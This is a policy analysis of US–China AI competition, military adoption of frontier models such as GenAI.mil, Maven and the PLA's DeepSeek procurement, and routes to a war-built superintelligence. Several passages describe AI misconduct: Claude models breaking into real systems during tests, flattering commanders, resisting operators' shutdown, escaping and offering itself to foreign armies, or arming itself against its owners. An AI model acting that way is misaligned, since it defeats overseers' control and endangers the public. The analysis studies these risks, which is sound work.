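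Chinese developers have since given up some speed and performance for safety. Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A company that cared only about catching up would not have done that. But the previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than any earlier Moonshot model, and it refused none of the British institute's hacking tasks. Because the model's weights are public, Moonshot can't correct these weaknesses in the copies that people already have.

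This evidence concerns misuse, and there is much less evidence about whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a very capable system. The best-known failures of control in 2026 happened in American companies. They include OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and four cases that Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. American companies may have tested more capable agents or disclosed more of what went wrong, but the record gives little support to the assumption that an American superintelligence would be better controlled than a Chinese one.

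### Pressure from China and pressure at home

A leader with several rivals has to keep all of them from overtaking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, its safety level can therefore be no higher than the lowest D/e among its rivals, where D is the leader's advantage over a rival and e is the enmity between them. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The American rival would allow a safety level of 0.5 and the Chinese rival only 0.33, so the Chinese rival would set the limit despite being further behind. If the Chinese rival were 0.6 behind, it would allow 0.67, and the American rival would set the limit instead.

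Nobody has measured these numbers, but the companies' conduct suggests that pressure from other American companies is at least as strong as pressure from China. The clauses in their safety policies apply to any rival developer and don't single out China. Jacob Coxon's complaint when he left Anthropic was also about other labs in general. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic, another American company, was in first place.

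China has more influence on what the American government does. A government can stop its own companies from competing by lowering safety standards if it imposes the same rules on all of them, but no government has that power over both OpenAI in the United States and Moonshot in China. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Fear of China therefore helps block rules that would ease the competitive pressure among American companies.

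How much such rules would shrink the American lead depends on what they slow down. If every American developer had to test each model for an extra month before release, but could train the next one in the meantime, the three-month lead would shrink by one month, but only once. A rule that slowed research itself by a quarter would shrink the lead by three months every year, so Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if they kept their present pace.

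## How frontier AI reaches the two militaries

The US armed forces and the PLA both get their most capable AI from commercial developers. The Pentagon contracts with companies such as Google and OpenAI, which adapt their closed models for it. The PLA can download an open-weight model without asking the developer, then pay a contractor to install it on a network with no internet connection. A developer that objects to military use therefore has more say in the United States, although Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in 2026 for objecting.

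| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Contract with the developer | Download, or a tender that a contractor wins |
| Adapting it | Developer makes a military version | Contractor or military unit adapts its own copy |
| Using it | GenAI.mil for unclassified work, other networks for classified work | Isolated military networks |
| Setting limits | Developer's terms, Pentagon policy, Congress and the courts | The Communist Party and the military chain of command |

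### The Pentagon's models

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

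All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. An officer can use ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's military version, to draft a supply plan, but can't give it a classified list of targets. The Pentagon wants to use it for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms.

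The Pentagon had been using Claude for classified work, which runs on separate networks. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Vincent reports that officials were moving this work to other suppliers and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

The Pentagon's main AI system for military operations is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources, shows commanders what is happening on a battlefield and helps them direct their forces. Its use grew quickly in 2026, after Pentagon leaders ordered that it become a program of record, with a regular place in the defence budget.

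The best-known wartime use of a frontier model was in the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, help identify targets and simulate battles. The day before the campaign began, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Staff officers do this kind of work before a commander decides, and the reported uses are not evidence that Claude attacked anything by itself.

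### The Super Intelligence Office

In November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Maven and supplies AI to the armed forces, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name comes from Trump's order on vocabulary. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) points out that the change marks no technical milestone. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programmes would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". The new name is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon is trying to build a superintelligence.

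It has become harder to tell who holds the office's senior posts, though. Its website, now SI.mil, lists only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. An unnamed source told Vincent that the programme's director had left that post and that several other senior jobs seemed vacant. A former military official warned that without transparency people might misuse AI or apply it to the wrong tasks.

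If Maven contributed to an attack on the wrong building, Congress would want to know who was responsible for the software. Foreign governments also have less information. Chinese analysts who see a "Super Intelligence Office" stop publishing details about itself may suspect that the office has changed more than its website.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the dispute began, based on a court opinion. The table lists the two court rulings that followed.

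| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
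| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down one designation of Anthropic as a risk |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds another, by two votes to one |

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides what the military may do with a model. If a contract allows any lawful use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy limit the military. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic's terms would have applied regardless of what the directive required.

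The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can replace a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. A commander also needs to know in advance that a system will work on any lawful mission. One argument against the Pentagon's position is that it can buy from another supplier if it dislikes a company's terms, as it has done. Another is that Amodei's worry that an automated drone army would never refuse an illegal order also applies to elected governments.

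Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but objected to further measures, including ordering other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with it.

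The second designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national security risk covered by that law. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

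The rulings are compatible. The Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A company such as Boeing can't use Claude on a Pentagon contract that involves those systems, but it can use Claude to design airliners. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering seeking further review.

The 180 days for removing Claude ran out on 2 September, but nine days later the Pentagon was still moving classified work off it. Reliance on a single model had given its developer some bargaining power, which may be why an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil should prevent "AI vendor lock". With three suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily drop any one of them, so each has less power to insist on its own terms.

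### From Chinese companies to the PLA

Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the PLA uses technology from civilian companies and research institutes. On 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to expand the military use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He gave no completion date. Chinese strategists use "intelligent" to describe a military with AI throughout its sensors, weapons and command posts, which is very different from a single superhuman system.

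Private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, as Cheung and Lau (2025) found in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Cheung and Lau suggest that private companies respond faster than state-owned ones. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which is based in a coal-mining region, sells computers based on Huawei's chips, and can bid for classified projects. DeepSeek doesn't have to be a party to such a contract, because anyone can download its models.

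PLA researchers like DeepSeek's models because they need less computing power and run on Chinese chips. A drone or a forward command post has little electricity and may lose its connection when an enemy jams it, so a model that runs on local hardware is more useful there than a more capable one in a distant data centre. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology also want to combine data from radar, satellites and drones so commanders can react faster to enemy jamming.

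### What the PLA has tried to buy

The best public evidence comes from notices in which PLA units describe what they want to buy. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from three years. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes more notices, which two House committees published in November 2026.

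| Date of notice | Model | What the unit wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui Province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
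| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Tools for writing software and building AI agents, without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range |

A cyber range is a simulated network where soldiers practise attack and defence. Both cyber range notices listed "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

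In a May 2025 notice, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B". This was presumably a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on answers from R1, in which case the laboratory wanted American chips to run a partly American model.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for them between 2023 and 2026. One unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. But many notices require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how many American chips the PLA uses. The requests show that some units want the chips, but not that the PLA depends on them.

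The committees also reported that people linked to the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

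The visits are hard to judge from outside. An army officer might visit an AI company to buy a product, see a demonstration or plan a joint project. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China covers the visits in a public annex of less than a page, and it also has a classified annex. The chairmen of both committees are Republicans who want tighter restrictions on Chinese models. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, under President Biden, for helping China's military modernise. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

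### What procurement records can and cannot prove

A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted and when. Such notices are good evidence of interest because officers write them to tell suppliers what to deliver. A unit that names four model families and requires all four to run without the internet has clearly thought about how to use them.

The notice can't show whether the project worked. The unit may have cancelled the purchase, received a system that failed its tests, or stopped using it after a month. Records of contract awards, which Cheung and Lau also used, show that a supplier was chosen but not whether soldiers used the product. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

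Counting notices can also mislead. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents that asked for DeepSeek in about six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. If "dozens" means 60, that is roughly one notice in 75,000. Several notices may also belong to one project. The two cyber range notices share their most distinctive phrases. The second could be a new attempt to buy the same system, or both units may have copied standard wording.

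The records can also understate adoption. A unit that downloads Qwen onto computers it already owns leaves no purchase notice, and the PLA has good reason to keep its most sensitive purchases off a public website. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't allow comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI. They still conclude that the PLA is "moving quickly" to deploy it, though the notices are better evidence of experiments than of weapons in regular use.

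### American models in Chinese military research

Research papers show what people at Chinese military institutions have built, at least in a laboratory. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

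In a 2025 paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, a Beijing unit that works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They considered foreign models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a model that monitors social media.

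Neither American model was near the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and Haiku was the smallest of the three Claude 3 models of 2024. These projects show that an old or cheap model can be useful to a military laboratory, and that keeping the PLA away from the newest American models wouldn't stop such work. Cheung thinks the papers have a more ambitious aim, which is to copy the reasoning of Western models into small systems the researchers control.

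The review also covers distillation used only to shrink a model. The National University of Defense Technology made an image-processing model small enough to run on a drone, so that the drone could analyse video and help with navigation and targeting after losing contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Engineers can do this kind of work with Chinese models alone, so the 80 papers did not necessarily all use American models.

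In an earlier study, the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had used models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Chinese ones, to build intelligence tools. It also found that they were probably focusing on specialised models, since general ones have limits in intelligence work.

### Caution inside the PLA

Chinese military writers don't all trust these systems. Cheung and Lau cite experts who found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other researchers reported that answers were slow or inconsistent on a poor network connection, and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Some of the criticism is also unreliable. Experts at an army academy apparently regard V3 as more compact than R1, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same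 size.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the body that commands China's armed forces, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" in command, intelligence and wargaming (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Sycophantic models tend to tell users what they want to hear. If a general already favoured one of three landing beaches and asked such a model to compare them, it would find reasons for his choice and play down the alternatives. His staff might then take its answer for an independent opinion.

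*PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in AI-assisted command, argued that although AI lets commanders see more of the battlefield and calculate faster, uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command and is harder to notice. A month later, the same newspaper's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) called human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war, because humans understand complex situations and bear the final responsibility.

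The doctrine that commanders decide is not new. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles by keyword and counted 45 from 2018, and 153 from 2025, that left the last word on operations using AI to a human commander. Articles about AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the doctrine's frequency relative to AI coverage rose only slightly, from about 5% to 6%.

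Lim treats these articles as evidence of the PLA's public commitments, because the newspaper publishes nothing without official approval. They aren't evidence of what officers think or what a unit would do in a war. If an enemy's missiles were two minutes away, a commander might approve whatever the computer proposed while still formally following the doctrine. Washington and Beijing also reached an understanding on human involvement in November 2026.

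The doctrine assumes that the PLA has good commanders. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two leaders at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his own officers explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI. That is an interpretation, since a leader who trusted his generals would also want AI if his main rival had it. Fear of a purge could also make the problem of flattery worse, because an officer afraid to contradict Xi is unlikely to defend a model's output when it conflicts with Xi's views.

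### Whether a company can refuse

American companies have refused military work before. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the forerunner of today's system, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon did not declare Google a risk to its supply chain, and seven years later Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

Anthropic suffered more for its refusal. It lost its military contracts, and Amodei said in February that the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over private industry for national defence. But Anthropic could criticise the government publicly, take it to court and win one of its two cases. It remains in business as a leading AI developer.

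No leading Chinese developer has publicly refused the PLA in this way. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with the country's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty extends, but a company would have to challenge it in courts the Party controls. Moonshot or DeepSeek could still quietly decline to provide a service, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

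A company that publishes its model weights would achieve little by refusing to supply the military. The original licence for DeepSeek's V3 prohibited military use, but DeepSeek could hardly have enforced that against its own country's army, and it released R1 under a standard open licence without the restriction. The PLA can also get physical products without the maker's agreement. The drone maker DJI says it doesn't sell to militaries, but McFaul and Bresnick found notices in which the PLA sought DJI drones, which a dealer could supply.

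American developers have the same problem if their weights are open. Meta's licence barred military uses of Llama, with later exceptions for the United States and some allies, but Chinese military researchers used it anyway. Closed weights give a developer more control, but not complete control. The researchers at the North University of China got text from Claude despite Anthropic's ban on sales in China.

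The practical difference between the two countries therefore depends partly on law and partly on how companies release their models. OpenAI would lose most of its power to refuse the Pentagon if it published the weights of its best model. If Alibaba kept its best model closed, the PLA would need the company's cooperation to run it on an isolated network, though the Chinese government could put far more pressure on Alibaba than on a foreign supplier.

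### What is documented in each country

Most of the evidence about the US military concerns systems already in use. Pentagon staff have chatbots for logistics and administration, and commanders use Maven to combine intelligence and plan operations. For China, the evidence mostly shows what units want to buy and what researchers have tried, including tools for intelligence, command, medical records and cyber training. The PLA may be using much more AI than this evidence shows. Experts told Euronews that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, even after public displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs (*‘AI is the key to global power status’*, 2026).

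There is no public evidence that either military has a programme to build a superintelligence. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial developers, not the government, build China's most capable models. The same is true in the United States, where the Pentagon buys access to models that companies developed for other customers.

The known purchases are also far too small for such a programme. Anthropic's whole Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of the estimated cost of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. The 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted would have had about one seventy-thousandth of that site's computing capacity. Either government could have a secret programme that doesn't appear in contracts or procurement notices, but its data centre would be harder to hide.

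## How a superintelligence could come to be built for war

A state that wanted a superintelligence for warfare would need far more than the AI its armed forces now buy. It would have to start a huge project of its own or take control of a company that already has the chips and the researchers.

A superintelligence counts as built for war if military aims shape its training and purpose, but not if it is a general system that an army starts using later. Armies use DJI's drones, for example, although the company designed them for civilian customers. The Pentagon, by contrast, designed the satellite navigation system GPS for its own forces, and drivers adopted it later.

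In unclear cases, it helps to ask whether the developer would have trained much the same system without any military interest. ChatGPT Mil does not count as built for war, because it is adapted from a commercial model that OpenAI would have trained anyway. The answer would be less clear if the Pentagon paid OpenAI to spend half of a model's training on war games.

### What military aims would change

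A commercial developer rewards its model for work that customers pay for, such as fixing software, and trains it to refuse some requests for help with weapons. A military developer would reward a model for winning simulated wars, breaking into networks, misleading an enemy and continuing to work under attack. It would also train away many refusals, since commanders can't rely on a system that might decline a lawful order. Some of these skills could make the system harder to control. A system that has learned to keep running when an enemy tries to disable it may also be able to keep running when its own operators try to switch it off.

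Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, list five uses for an advanced military AI: planning strategy, directing forces, running nuclear warning and retaliation, making new weapons, and carrying out cyberattacks. They think a failure in any of these could cause a global catastrophe, even if the AI never improved itself. A strategic planner, for example, might advise its government that it must strike immediately or lose permanently. They also worry about how such systems would define an enemy, because two opposing AIs that each tried to kill everyone on the other side would together be trying to kill everyone.

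Military aims would also change who is in command. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each can make a decision that harms millions of people. A military superintelligence would keep that power concentrated but move it from a chief executive to a president or a party leader, and secrecy would make it harder for others to check how that leader used it. The British and American institutes that published tests of Kimi K3 could not publish similar tests of a classified system.

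### Three routes

The first superintelligence could come from a state-run military project, from a private developer that a state takes over or directs, or from a private developer that keeps its system to civilian use. The chance that it is built for war is the sum over these routes:

P(built for war) = Σ P(route) × P(military purpose | route)

The second factor is the chance that a superintelligence developed by that route would have a military purpose. The numbers in the table are only illustrative. The two columns on racing show what happens if a race makes governments more likely to start their own projects.

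| Route | Chance of military purpose | Chance of route | Product | Chance of route in a race | Product in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run military project | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Private system under state direction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| Private system for civilian use | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.50 |

Racing raises the total chance of a military purpose from 0.34 to 0.50, even though the chance on each route stays the same. Both totals assume that someone builds a superintelligence. If the chance of that were 0.5, both would be halved.

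Even for a state-run military project, the probability is less than 1, because defence ministries sometimes pay for general research. The Pentagon financed the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which researchers used mostly to share computers and send messages. The probability for the civilian route is more than 0, because a company's leaders could secretly train their system to help them seize power.

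The 0.3 for a private system under state direction may be the least certain number. Lowering it to 0.1 would make the total without a race 0.24, and raising it to 0.6 would make the total 0.49. The total therefore depends heavily on why a government would step in.

### The "Manhattan Project" proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or beats humans in every cognitive field and surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

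The commission recommended that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority a government defence order can have. A chipmaker would have to fill a DX-rated order before ordinary commercial ones, so the project could get chips ahead of a company such as Meta.

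Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the original Manhattan Project had also relied on contractors. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made the project's plutonium, but the army decided how to use it. The commission gave the defense secretary a role in supplying the AGI project but did not specify who would command the resulting system or whether it would be a weapon. The proposal could therefore lead to a military project or to private systems under looser state direction.

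When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were risks along the way, but he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He did not explain in his reply how the American government would control it.

The case for urgency also relied on a claim by another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", according to ThePrint. The public evidence on the Chinese government's aims does not support this claim. Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

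### What came of it

Two years later, there is no public sign that Congress has funded the programme. The closest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Trump's order directed the Energy Department to combine its resources on a secure platform, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for the mission from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

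The Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. These figures come from *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese website Huxiu. Its headline calls Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI age, but the article describes a system meant for scientific discovery, not a bigger chatbot.

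The military does have a share in Genesis. The American Institute of Physics reports that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in a later year. If both sums are part of the $5 billion, the military share is about 30%. That money could pay for much weapons research, but it is less than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 has cost.

American officials have made Genesis and related work sound more like a weapons race than they are. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, Gibbons recalls. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces "a race for Super Intelligence", but the initiatives it lists include Genesis, faster permits for data centres and lessons for schoolchildren. In October 2026 Trump put his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super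 Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. Someone in Beijing who saw only the names could easily believe that American intelligence agencies were building a superintelligence.

### Whether China has an equivalent

No public evidence shows that China has a state project to build AGI, for military or civilian purposes. The closest thing to one is its effort to make its own chips. China does have experience with secret weapons projects, including the one that led to its first atomic bomb test in 1964, when it was very poor.

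If the Communist Party wanted a military superintelligence, it would probably have to pool the chips and researchers of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It could do so faster than Washington, because it needs no vote in Congress and a company has little chance of stopping it in court. But being able to act quickly doesn't show that it plans to, and outsiders know less about Chinese military budgets than about American ones.

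### How a state could take over a private developer

American executives openly discuss whether the government will take over their companies. In March 2026 Sam Altman said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in June that people who wanted to nationalise the leading AI developers had momentum, Fortune (2026) reported.

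Most current proposals for public stakes in AI companies have no military aim. Trump has talked about the public becoming "a partner" of the companies, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and the government already owns shares in chipmakers, mining firms and quantum computing companies. His motive is profit, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, according to Fortune (2026).

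The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also support public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that it could align AI models with democratic values instead of corporate profits.

The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic had a clearer military purpose. A government that used the law this way could direct a developer without owning any shares in it.

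Public ownership set up for civilian purposes could also be put to military use later. If Congress created a fund to pay dividends from several AI developers, the government would gain votes on their boards, and a later president might use those votes to demand military work. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a plan for responding if a company reports that it is about to build a superintelligence, so any estimate of the likelihood or purpose of a government takeover is mostly guesswork.

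### How the lead changes the chances

If the United States had a wide lead, Washington would have less reason to start its own project. American developers would probably be earning enough money not to need state funding. China would have more reason to start a military project, because it would fear what the United States might do with its lead. But with about a seventh of America's compute, China would be unlikely to finish first.

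A wide American lead lowers the chance of a state-run project, but it could make a military purpose more likely if the government did step in. Domination would look more achievable, and both Aschenbrenner and Amodei have proposed turning an American lead into military superiority. Keeping the lead would also require secrecy. If intelligence officials decided who could enter a laboratory and what it could publish, they would gain influence over its work.

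The security dilemma is strongest near parity, because each government can imagine the other reaching superintelligence first. They would also find it hard to reassure each other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so China could not easily tell whether an American system was for designing medicines or planning a war. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma fueled in large part by Silicon Valley's commercial products. If fear led both governments to classify their companies' research, each would know even less about the other and have more reason to assume a military purpose. These pressures would make both state routes more likely, and a military purpose more likely on each.

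Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This could help a civilian developer show that its system was not a weapon, but it would do little about a government that left the marks off its military systems.

Near parity between the US and China has not yet led to a publicly known military AGI project. Even after Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, the US government did not start building its own model. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter as much as its capabilities. Both governments may act differently once they think a superintelligence is close.

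If China took a clear lead, Washington would be under great pressure to act. The commissioner Randall Schriver told Axios that he would worry most if Americans were complacent while "China surged ahead". Taking over an existing developer would be quicker than starting from nothing. It might also be cheap, since investors could abandon American companies whose customers preferred Chinese models, leaving the government as their main source of money. A takeover prompted by fear of China would be much more likely to have a military purpose than one that began with Sanders's tax.

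The first superintelligence would then more likely be Chinese, so China's decisions would affect the total risk most. The Chinese government might stop companies such as Moonshot from publishing their best weights and give the PLA early access to them. Or it might treat a superintelligence mainly as a way to improve factories and hospitals, as its current AI policy suggests. The evidence is weakest for the case in which China leads.

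### Why an AI or its owner might seek military power

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an advanced AI would want weapons almost whatever its final goal was. If its goal concerned the whole world, it would come into conflict with others who wanted something different, including its owners, governments, other developers and other AIs, and it would have to defeat them or give up. Even an AI that wanted only to protect people might decide that it had to stop every dangerous AI on Earth first. Turchin and Denkenberger use "militarisation" to mean making anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, including hacking tools as well as missiles.

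They expect more weapons if several AIs appear close together. If 1,000 teams succeeded at random times during one year, the average gap between successes would be almost nine hours. With ten teams, which is closer to the number at the frontier, it would be about a month. That could still be too short for the first AI to make itself safe from the second.

Turchin and Denkenberger also expect military projects to have an advantage over civilian ones. An AI that cooperates with its owners gets chips, electricity and repairs from them, while one that rebels must escape them as it tries to improve itself. They infer that the winning AI will probably belong to people who want power over the outside world, most likely a military. But a commercial developer also gives a cooperative AI everything it needs, and at present it has more chips to offer. The argument therefore gives a stronger reason to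 expect an obedient AI to beat a rebellious one than to expect a military AI to beat a commercial one.

The argument about owners is more convincing. If nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, even a leader who wanted to rule the world would have reason to wait. Once a reliable method existed, the people most eager to use it might be those who wanted to dominate others. Better control would then reduce the danger of an AI that disobeys but increase the danger from its owner.

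An AI that armed itself for a good purpose might never disarm, because it could always find another possible enemy to prepare for, even aliens. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such an AI to the Soviet Union, which claimed to exist for the workers but spent enormous amounts on its armed forces.

An escaped AI might also offer itself to an army. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending copies of its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. In this way, a system that a company trained for office work could become a state's weapon.

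A civilian AI that arms itself was not built for war, but it would harm its victims just as much. If the 0.02 in the table became 0.5 to include such systems, the total without a race would rise from 0.34 to 0.48.

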